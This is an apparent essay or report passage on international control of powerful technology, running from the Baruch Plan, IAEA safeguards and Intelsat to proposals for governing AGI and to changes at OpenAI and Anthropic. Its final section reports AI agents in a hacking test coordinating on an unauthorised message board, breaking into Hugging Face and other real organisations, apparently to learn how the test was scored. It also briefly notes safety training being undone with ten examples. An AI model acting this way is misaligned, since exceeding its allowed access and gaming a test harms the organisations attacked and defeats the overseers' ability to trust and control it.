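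Ownership would make cheating much easier to spot. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, and nobody would have to prove what the ore was for. The Authority's own research would keep its staff up to date. The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if the scheme collapsed and governments seized the ones on their territory, none would have a decisive lead.

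The plan had weak points. It relied on "denaturing" fuel so that nobody could easily use it in a bomb. Experts at the time believed this was technically possible, but *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) says it is not. The consultants also left open when the United States would stop making bombs.

### Baruch's terms and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American plan to the UN commission. Baruch's plan kept the Authority but gave private companies a larger role in mining and refining. His speech of June 14, 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), also called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. The UN Charter lets any of five great powers veto enforcement by the Security Council, but Baruch wanted no veto in atomic matters. The Carnegie Endowment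 (2005) points out that automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that put disarmament first.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants? | The Authority | The Authority | National governments |
| When do American bombs go? | At a late stage, with no date | Once controls are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
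| Who punishes violators? | The report leaves this open | The UN, without a veto | Each state under its own law, with the Security Council veto intact |

Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, called Gromyko's offer disingenuous because it obscured the basic issue, inspection (*The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, 1946). Delegates privately thought Baruch's veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Acheson considered it pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to fight, whatever the voting rules. But Baruch had told the American public that the clause was essential, which left him little room to drop it.

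The order of the steps was a harder problem. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held two cards, its secret research and its unknown uranium reserves. Baruch wanted an early survey of uranium, which would have shown the Americans the Soviet reserves before they decided whether to continue. Gromyko's sequence put the United States at a disadvantage instead, because it would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether Soviet factories were making their own.

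The Soviet Union shifted its position on inspection in late 1946. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes documents from Stalin's files that record the change. In October a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether, and on November 9 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council. According to a parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand, Soviet delegates later complained that the Americans had insisted on inspection until Moscow offered it and had then played down its importance.

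On December 30 the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's principles, including the ban on vetoes. The vote was ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, so it never took effect. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

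### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They particularly stress a conflict between openness and security. The United States would not give up its bombs unless inspectors could search the Soviet Union thoroughly. But a thorough search would have revealed the locations of Soviet atomic plants to American bomber crews, at a time when some American generals favoured attacking those plants.

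American officials also saw little need to make concessions for an agreement. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, likened the contest with Soviet industry to an oxcart against a car, and one war plan assumed that the American monopoly would probably last until 1956. By mid-1946, in Zaidi and Dafoe's view, Washington was negotiating only for propaganda. The Soviet Union also wanted propaganda, along with information about the American programme.

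Other historians divide the blame differently. Shane Maddock argues that Baruch designed his plan as an obvious propaganda ploy. Holloway stresses that Stalin began a crash programme in August 1945 to build the bomb, and quotes Gromyko's later statement that Stalin would certainly not have given it up. Vladislav Zubok speculates that if Stalin had died that autumn, his successors might have been more accommodating.

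Maddock could be right about Baruch's motives even if no American offer would have satisfied Stalin. The best evidence that none would have is Stalin's crash programme to build a bomb, which began ten months before Baruch presented his plan. The cables about inspection are weaker evidence, since by then Stalin was responding to Baruch's terms rather than the milder ones in the Acheson–Lilienthal report. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing strong conclusions from the outcome of a single case. They find it more surprising that the United States seriously considered giving up its nuclear monopoly.

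### A weaker agency and an unequal treaty

In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a more modest plan, under which countries with nuclear material would give some of it to an international bank for peaceful use but keep their weapons. The Soviet Union at first demanded a ban on the bomb but later joined the talks, and the IAEA's founding statute took effect in July 1957. The bank was little used, because the nuclear powers preferred to supply friendly countries directly. The agency helped countries use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power generation, and inspected some of their plants to check that they were not using this help for military purposes.

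*You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a forum post from June 2026, calls the IAEA a much weaker successor to the 1946 plan. The agency owned no mines, ran no power stations and had no control over American or Soviet bombs, which made it acceptable to both governments.

The agency's work grew after the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The treaty allowed only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 to keep nuclear weapons. These were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The other members promised never to acquire them and to let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. In return, they could use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty set no deadline for those negotiations and gave no one the job of enforcing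 the promise. Nearly every state eventually joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did.

### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the checks that the agency uses to detect whether a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons. For a country without permitted weapons, they work as follows:

1. The government declares all its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of each plant.
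2. Plant operators record what arrives, what leaves and what remains, and the government sends these accounts to the agency.
3. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. They weigh and sample material, check the seals on containers and review footage from the agency's cameras.
4. If something is wrong and the government cannot explain it, the agency's director general reports to its Board of Governors, which has 35 member states.
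5. If the Board finds that the country has broken its agreement, it reports the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

The accounting works like a shop's stock check. Suppose a plant begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg. It should have 105 kg left. If inspectors find 104.5 kg, the half-kilogram gap may be due to theft or only to imprecise measurement. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so this gap would not by itself cause alarm. But a large reprocessing plant may handle 8,000 kg a year, and a 1% measurement error there would be 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, so the agency also relies on cameras, seals and continuous monitoring.

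In recent years the agency has had a regular budget of a little over €400 million. The United States pays about a quarter of it, and somewhat more than a third goes to verification. The agency has about 2,500 staff, including roughly 300 inspectors who cover more than 1,300 sites. The consultants of 1946 thought a single enrichment plant might need about 300 inspectors.

The IAEA's Board can refer a case to the Security Council without unanimous agreement, but any of the Council's five permanent members can still veto sanctions. These are the same five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. Baruch had tried to remove the veto over such sanctions, but he failed.

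### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found no declared nuclear material missing. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in the country, and they discovered a large secret nuclear weapons programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors had no right to enter on their routine visits.

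One of Iraq's methods separated uranium with huge electromagnets. The Americans had used it for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned it as inefficient, and few outsiders expected anyone to revive it. Inspectors missed it, even though it was not the kind of new technique that the consultants of 1946 had worried about. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired into the air when inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away.

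The agency had checked declared material competently but had made little effort to find undeclared material. It could have asked for a special inspection elsewhere in Iraq, but it had no evidence to justify one. In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement. A country that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its research on the fuel cycle and its manufacture of key equipment, such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They can also swab surfaces to test for traces of uranium or plutonium.

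About 140 states have brought the IAEA's Additional Protocol into force. But it is voluntary, so a government planning to cheat can refuse to sign it. The protocol also took six years to adopt, even though the IAEA's failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program was public and embarrassing.

### North Korea and Iran

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. Their samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites in 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. The Board referred the case to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. An agreement with the United States in 1994 froze the plutonium programme for eight years. After the agreement collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty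 in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Council then imposed sanctions, but in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them.

The agency detected the deception more than a decade before the first test. This gave other governments time to act, but they disagreed about what to do, and none wanted a war on the Korean peninsula.

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. The Board referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and sanctions followed. Under a deal with six major powers in 2015, Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment and much closer inspection. The agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later.

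On June 12, 2025, the Board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and American aircraft later bombed three nuclear sites. The agency estimated that Iran then had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Iran suspended cooperation, then let inspectors return to only some sites. At the end of 2025 the agency still could not verify where this uranium was.

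Iran's case suggests that verification cannot sustain a bargain by itself. In 2018 Iran lost the benefits of the deal even though inspectors were confirming that it complied, and in 2025 the attacks on its plants made inspection harder. Stalin's fear that inspectors would help an attacker find his plants now looks less paranoid, although Israel and the United States had their own intelligence.

### Rivals and the countries without the bomb

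Supporters of an AI agency often cite the IAEA, with good reason, as proof that rivals can cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the agency while aiming thousands of warheads at each other, and in 1967 they submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They cooperated without the sense of community that Niebuhr thought a world government would need.

When the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear controls, they were mostly agreeing to restrain other countries. For example, neither wanted West Germany to have its own bomb. When they limited their own missiles, starting in 1972, they negotiated separate treaties and checked each other with their own satellites and, later, their own inspectors. The IAEA inspects civil plants in the five nuclear-weapon states only if those states have offered them for inspection. The precedent is therefore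 stronger for an agreement in which the United States and China keep dangerous AI from spreading to other countries than for one in which an agency limits what the two of them build.

Critics in India and elsewhere object that the treaty preserved an unequal order, which some call nuclear apartheid. The five still have their weapons more than half a century after promising to negotiate disarmament. The number of warheads worldwide fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 in 2025, but mainly through agreements and unilateral cuts at the end of the Cold War. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

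Countries without the bomb once had some leverage over this promise, because the treaty's original term was 25 years and its members had to decide in 1995 whether to extend it. They extended it indefinitely, in exchange for political commitments that the five could ignore without penalty. The non-nuclear states thereby gave up the kind of opportunity Parliament had used to demand changes when the East India Company's charter expired. In 2017, 122 states adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it. These results are discouraging for Nagel's hope that people can reform an unjust global institution once it exists.

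Still, the countries without the bomb also gained from the bargain, because it gave each of them some assurance about its neighbours. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. The agency and the treaty were not solely responsible, since American allies could rely on American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons programmes. The treaty also did not create the inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states, though it gave that inequality legal recognition.

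### How AI differs from uranium

Nuclear safeguards depend on accounting for material, so if someone takes a kilogram of plutonium, the accounts show a gap. But a thief can copy a trained AI model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and leave the original untouched. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) nevertheless calls for a body that would do for AI something like what the IAEA does for nuclear energy. The paper proposes focusing controls on computing hardware, partly because developers have already published the weights of many models. One website hosted more than two million public models by 2025.

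Chips are closer to uranium, because inspectors can count them and few places have large numbers of them. Gomes cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in AI clusters and China about 15%. But chips are easy to hide in ordinary trade. American prosecutors say one network smuggled restricted chips worth at least $160 million in about seven months. Counting chips also doesn't show how they are used, since the same chips can run a customer service system or train a dangerous model. Proposals for a treaty body try to address this with checks on how data centres use their chips.

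The danger threshold for AI would also change over time. Eight kilograms of plutonium has been a usable threshold for decades, but AI developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. Gomes describes an experiment in which researchers undermined a commercial model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. An agency could not realistically detect work on that scale, so its limits would have to apply mainly to the large training runs that produce new frontier models.

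Zaidi and Dafoe also point to political differences. Governments owned the early nuclear industry, while private companies develop most AI and sell it throughout the economy. An authority that took over the dangerous stages of AI development would have to buy out or override some of the world's richest firms. The bombing of Hiroshima had shown people what nuclear weapons could do, whereas the accident risks of AI are harder to picture and depend more on theory. A country that can survive a nuclear attack and strike back gains little from more warheads, so its government can safely stop building them. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop giving its owner an advantage.

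## Intelsat and proposals to develop advanced AI through a shared company

Intelsat was an international organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own a worldwide system of communications satellites. Members paid for the system and voted in proportion to their use of it. The American member, a company called Comsat, began with 61% of the votes and ran the satellites for the other members. Unlike the Baruch Plan, Intelsat did not need Soviet consent, and its first satellite was in orbit within a year. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Rose Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill propose it as a model for developing advanced AI. The paper was published by Forethought, a research group that studies how society could prepare for very capable AI.

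### Why Washington shared control

The Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first person into orbit, but the United States was ahead in communications satellites. Two days after Yuri Gagarin's flight in April 1961, President Kennedy asked his aides how to win the space race. They suggested a moon landing and a global satellite system, and he announced both in May.

AT&T, which owned most American telephone service, already wanted to build its own satellite system. It was working on satellites in medium orbits. These satellites move across the sky, so a network needs many of them, as well as expensive ground stations. Most of AT&T's overseas traffic went to Europe, and it had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. The US government wanted influence in those countries and preferred satellites that stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations.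 In 1962 Congress authorized Comsat, a private company with a mandate to build a global system with other countries. The president appointed three of its 15 directors.

Washington shared control of Intelsat because it wanted a propaganda victory, and imposing a system on other countries would have made poor propaganda. It also needed some cooperation, because an international body in which each country had one vote allocated radio frequencies, and other countries had to build ground stations or let Americans build them. No foreign government forced Washington to share control. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology.

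American officials kept the UN and developing countries out of the talks because they feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays and that poorer countries would demand one vote each. They insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to the Europeans, who bargained as a bloc. The parties reached an agreement in August 1964, two years after Congress acted. In return for terms that suited it, the United States promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later. It expected to have less bargaining power by then, but it would already have made the important early choices, such as the type of satellite.

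### What Comsat could block and what it could pass

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) divided 100 votes among 19 prospective members. Comsat received 61, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, and the other 15 members shared the remaining 18.4. The negotiators had estimated each country's use from its telephone traffic. They included long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American share. Each member's share of the costs matched its share of the votes, so Comsat's part of the estimated $200 million was $122 million.

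Comsat could block any proposal because the other members had only 39 votes. It could also pass routine matters with its own votes, but a meeting was valid only if other members with at least 8.5 votes attended.

On 14 listed subjects, including budgets, large contracts and the choice of satellite, a proposal needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had. Comsat, the largest member, had 61 votes, so it needed 73.5. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 votes between them, which brought it to 69.5, so it still needed some European support. But for certain decisions about setting up the first system, the required margin fell to 8.5 if the members had not agreed within 60 days. Comsat could then win with those three allies alone, so a united Europe could delay such a decision for two months but not stop it.

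New members diluted existing members' shares, but the treaty capped newcomers' combined share at 17%, so Comsat's share could not fall below about 50.6%. Forethought notes that members took most decisions unanimously. This does not mean they had equal influence, since a member who is sure to lose a vote may not bother to object.

Talks on the permanent agreements began in 1969, and the agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped any member at 40% of the votes on a new board of governors, however much it used the system. Under *Article IX*, in the copy kept by Japan's space agency, JAXA, a proposal on a matter of substance needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, whatever their votes. On a board of 20, any 17 governors could therefore overrule Comsat, which needed three allies to block such a proposal.

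| Type of decision | Votes needed | Could Comsat block it alone? | Could Comsat pass it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, from 1964 | A majority of votes cast | Yes | Yes, if enough others attended |
| Listed subjects, from 1964 | 73.5 | Yes | No, it needed 12.5 more |
| Some listed subjects after 60 days | 69.5 | Yes | No, it needed 8.5 more |
| Matters of substance, from 1973 | Two-thirds from at least four governors, or all governors but three | No | No |

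The American share kept falling as other countries used the satellites more, reaching roughly a quarter by the 1980s. Comsat also lost its role as manager in 1979. Poorer countries gained a little influence because five or more small investors from one region could share a governor, however little they had paid in, and every government had one vote in a separate assembly.

The promise to renegotiate gave others a date at which to make demands, much as the expiry of the East India Company's charter had. The shrinking American lead also helped. If the lead had been growing, the Europeans would have had less bargaining power in the 1969 talks than in 1964.

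### The Soviet rival and the sale of Intelsat

The Soviet Union had little reason to join Intelsat, which an American company managed. Most Soviet long-distance communications were domestic, so a formula based mainly on international calls would have given the country very few votes. It proposed a rival, Intersputnik, in 1968 and founded it with eight allies in 1971. Each member had one vote, although the Soviet Union supplied the satellites. Intersputnik remained tiny by comparison, but its existence suggests that weighted voting helped to keep the Soviet Union out of Intelsat, even though it had also helped to bring in the United States.

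Intelsat covered every inhabited continent by 1969, about two years later than the treaty had planned, and had almost no competition in international satellite communications for over a decade. Then countries launched domestic and regional satellites, President Reagan allowed American firms to compete with it in 1984, and fibre-optic cables took much of its telephone business. Intelsat could not charge poor countries more than rich ones, so when competition forced prices down in rich countries, poor countries benefited too. After the Cold War the United States had less interest in winning those countries over with cheap satellite links, and the members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

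A small treaty organisation, ITSO, survived to protect public interests in the system, including orbital positions that its members regard as a common heritage. Members approved an amendment about those positions in 2007, and the director general was still reporting on it in June 2026, according to ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026).

### "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill developed the comparison with Intelsat into a detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Nine countries would found a company to build it. They are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South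 Korea, which are essential to making chips. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founders so that China is more likely to join later. The company would hire one or more existing developers to do the technical work.

The United States would own 52% of the company, and the other founders would share 15%. The plan reserves 10% for all countries that follow the rules, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%. Only countries could vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

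The second of these conditions matters because the United States could have two-thirds of the vote by itself. If the 23% went entirely to companies, which have no vote, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%. Only the need for five other founders' consent would then restrain it, and the draft treaty at the end of MacAskill's plan omits that condition. The other founders would also have far less weight than America's partners had in 1964, when they held 39%.

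Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations outside the project without the project's permission, and to let the project check that the model could not do much to automate AI research. Non-member countries that kept to the same limit would get cheap access to some models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut off all AI-related trade with countries that broke the limit.

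To stop the United States from taking the finished system, the project would put half its data centres in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have a switch that could shut the data centres down. The project would also encrypt the model's weights so that unlocking them required at least two-thirds of the founders. Cryptographers can do this with a method called secret sharing. To split a secret number so that any two people can recover it, they draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number and give each person a different point on the line. Two points determine the line, but one point reveals nothing about the number. If the secret number is the decryption key and the line is replaced by a curve that takes six points to determine, any six of the nine founders could recover the key but five could not. This protects a stored model better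 than one in use, because a data centre has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

MacAskill calls the plan's membership unjust to most of the world's people and defends it only as perhaps the best that the United States would accept. He worries that the project might be slow and badly run, and that it could concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. In a footnote to the copy that Forethought posted on a discussion forum, he says he has become more hesitant about the plan since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that AI will improve less explosively, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make it safe. He also doubts that the US government would accept the shutdown switches. As a milder alternative, each founder could own some of the chips and have the means to destroy its own.

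The plan is also weak on timing. It calls for a permanent agreement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. Intelsat's partners could expect to catch up with the United States before they renegotiated, but if AGI gave its owner a growing advantage, America's partners in the AI company would renegotiate when they had the least leverage.

### The first developer as a world government

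In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) give a further reason for involving several governments, which is that the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it. The project's board would decide whose instructions the AI follows. If the AI could then improve itself very quickly, the project might soon be able to automate most of the economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from catching up. It would give some of that power back only if it chose to. They think this outcome depends on how fast and how concentrated progress is, which nobody knows.

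They argue that a company is the least likely kind of developer to gain such power, because its government could see what was happening and seize the company. But if a company did gain that power, its chief executive or largest shareholders could rule everyone. They therefore prefer a coalition of democracies. In a deliberately simple model, they give each democratic leader a 20% chance of wanting to be an autocrat. If taking over the project required four leaders to conspire, the chance that all four would want to be autocrats would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

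That calculation assumes that the leaders' aims are independent. If there were even a 5% chance that one political movement would win power in all four countries, the true risk would be at least 5%. Ebenezer Dukakis similarly replied that citizens of different democracies often divide along the same political lines, so the project could become a single point of failure. Another commenter, damc4, objected that officials in control of AGI might use it for themselves, as a company's owners might, and preferred to spread training over many small computers.

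MacAskill and Hadshar accept that a coalition is better placed than a single country to become a world government, because it would have more military power, control the whole chip supply chain and face fewer opponents. Bringing more governments into the coalition makes it less likely that one person ends up in charge, but leaves fewer outsiders able to resist it. Kant's objection to a world state, as Fang reads it, applies here, because such a coalition would have few rivals to push it to improve.

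### Open Global Investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving AGI in the hands of one or more companies that would sell shares to people, pension funds and governments everywhere, including governments that the United States regards as rivals. Any one country's share might be limited to 20%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes this model as close to the status quo. The companies' boards would meet more often than usual and have stronger means of checking on managers. The host government, probably the American one, would still regulate the companies and could stop a dangerous release, but it would promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell.

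Bostrom thinks a shared company would make dangerous projects harder to pursue, because both the company and the government would have to approve them. If the state ran AI development itself, the government's approval would be enough. Rich and powerful people in many countries would also own shares in the company, which would give them a reason to defend the arrangement.

However, wide ownership does not guarantee wide control. Bostrom suggests several classes of shares with, for illustration, 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Suppose a company sells a million ordinary shares with one vote each and gives its founders 1,000 shares with 1,000 votes each. The founders then have half the votes with only 0.1% of the shares. Bostrom would like both profits and votes to be widely spread, but founders will often want to keep control.

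### Comparing the two plans

Bostrom's plan looks easier to adopt than MacAskill's. It needs no treaty, private investors can pay for it, and the companies would prefer it to working as contractors for an international project. But the parts that go beyond present practice depend on the American government giving up powers it has recently been using more. In June 2026 it barred foreigners from using one model, so it seems unlikely to invite China to buy a fifth of the company that made it. MacAskill's plan would require more from more governments. He thinks leaders are more likely to set up such a project if they come to expect an explosive advance in AI, but he thinks they probably won't.

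Bostrom and MacAskill both want to prevent one country from taking everything, but they trust different kinds of law. Bostrom points out that the United States promised Britain full cooperation on atomic energy in 1943 and 1944 and cut it off in 1946. Congress can override even a ratified treaty with a later statute, and American courts will then follow the statute. But the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue for it. This is a good argument that foreign shareholders' money would be protected, but a weaker one that they would keep any power, because a government could pay them in full and still take control of the AI, or leave their shares alone and forbid the company to serve their countries. MacAskill's shutdown switches would at least give partners a way to respond without going to an American court, if Washington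 agreed to them. Bostrom suggests similar switches as an addition to his model.

MacAskill's plan would give countries outside the founding group part of the profits without requiring them to buy anything. India, with about 18% of the world's population, would receive a little over 0.9% of the company's equity. But countries that stayed outside would apparently get no say in the company's decisions. Under Bostrom's plan, anyone could get votes by buying shares, but most people could not afford them. If a company were worth $1 trillion, a Kenyan pension fund would have to spend $100 million to own 0.01% of it.

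Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but argues that a nationalised American project would be worse. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Worldwide share ownership has a coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92, while a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would have one of about 0.96. The comparison leaves out Intelsat-style projects, which would reserve something for outsiders. Bostrom concedes that other countries might see such a project as more legitimate, and that under his model most of the tax would go to the host country.

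Readers raised further objections on LessWrong, an online forum where Bostrom posted the paper. One, who had turned down an early invitation to invest in Anthropic, thought the proposal would reward founders and early investors for making the world less safe. Bostrom replied that they had acted under the existing rules and that governments could still tax very large gains more heavily. Another reader warned that a company's managers could shape a superintelligent system to favour themselves over the other shareholders. Bostrom answered that officials and the heads of charities abuse their positions too, and that critics would need to show that companies are worse. His answer is fair as a comparison with a government project, but it doesn't show that shareholders could detect or stop such manipulation.

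Another reader asked whether the model would work in China, where courts protect investors less reliably. Bostrom replied that a Chinese company would count as an example of his model only if foreign investors had reasonable assurance that their rights would be respected, so weak courts make the model less likely there but not less desirable. The same test applies to the United States, where investors would have to believe that the US government would keep its promises after a company had built something of enormous military value.

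## What frontier AI companies have changed under pressure

Bostrom's plan would leave advanced AI with private companies and rely partly on their boards to restrain managers. OpenAI's board tried to restrain its chief executive in November 2023 but failed within five days. OpenAI and Anthropic have since changed how they govern themselves, and in 2026 both slowed part of their work after OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company.

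### OpenAI's board and two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated aim of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity. It needed more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it set up a commercial subsidiary and capped investors' profits. The cap for the earliest investors was 100 times their stake. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and had no duty to make money for investors.

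On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him but could not keep the company running without its staff.

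In December 2024 OpenAI announced a restructuring in which the nonprofit would give up control. Former employees and charities objected, and so did Elon Musk, a co-founder who now owned a competitor. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, had more leverage, because they can go to court to protect a charity's assets. OpenAI also had a deadline, because investors led by SoftBank had agreed to put in $40 billion but could cut that to $20 billion if the company had not restructured by the end of 2025.

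OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave its nonprofit in control and finished the restructuring that October. The nonprofit received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation and the right to appoint and remove its directors, who may weigh a public purpose against profit. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' profits.

The attorneys general set conditions for not opposing the deal. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release, and its chair may not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also warn the attorneys general of important changes to its governance. These conditions are harder to abandon than a company policy because officials outside OpenAI can act if it breaks them. Their main weakness is that the two boards have almost the same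 members, so the nonprofit's directors are mostly supervising themselves.

### Anthropic's trust and its pledge to pause

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, also as a public benefit corporation. In 2023 it described its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They would gradually gain the power to elect most of its directors. The trustees can replace directors who put profit ahead of safety, but they do not approve or stop models. Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's owners gave up some control when they created the trust. The trust has not faced a public fight like the one at OpenAI, so nobody knows whether the trustees could win one.

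Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, also from 2023, tied safeguards to what a model could do. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) explains its levels. A level 2 model might give instructions for a biological weapon, but not reliably or in more detail than an internet search would. A level 3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make one. Before releasing a level 3 model, Anthropic had to protect it better against theft and block dangerous answers. If Anthropic could not do so in time, it had to weaken the model or postpone the release.

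The policy slightly delayed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Safety staff feared that the model might have reached level 3, just as Anthropic was closing an investment that valued it at more than $61 billion. Amodei, the chief executive, ordered more tests. After almost a week the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now consider a pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Its leaders argued that pausing would not make anyone safer while others carried on. The change did the company no visible harm, and nine months later it completed the largest initial public offering on record.

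Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, had defended such revisions in advance. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares company commitments to the first version of a product, which its makers release early and improve as they learn. He advised critics to worry less about loose wording and more about how often companies revise their rules and whether they settle the open questions. That advice is sensible for technical details such as what to test, but it is much less reassuring about the pledge to pause, because the pledge had to withstand pressure from rival companies.

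### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could break into computer systems. The agents were supposed to work separately, but many joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. The attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored.

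Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic then checked its own tests and announced on July 30 that its models had breached three real organisations.

For two weeks, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It also held back its largest planned run until August 28. Anthropic suspended outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. Outsiders knew about these delays only from the companies' own announcements, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

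AI companies also faced pressure from their own employees. Some called for a slower pace in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill everyone. Employees have leverage because companies compete hard for a small number of experts, but they do not always use it to push for restraint. In 2023, OpenAI employees used it to defeat the board.

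### Amodei's essay and the embedded evaluators

On September 12, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that used the letter's phrase and linked to the letter. He argued for slowing down because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved group of agents might do. He feared that such a group could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

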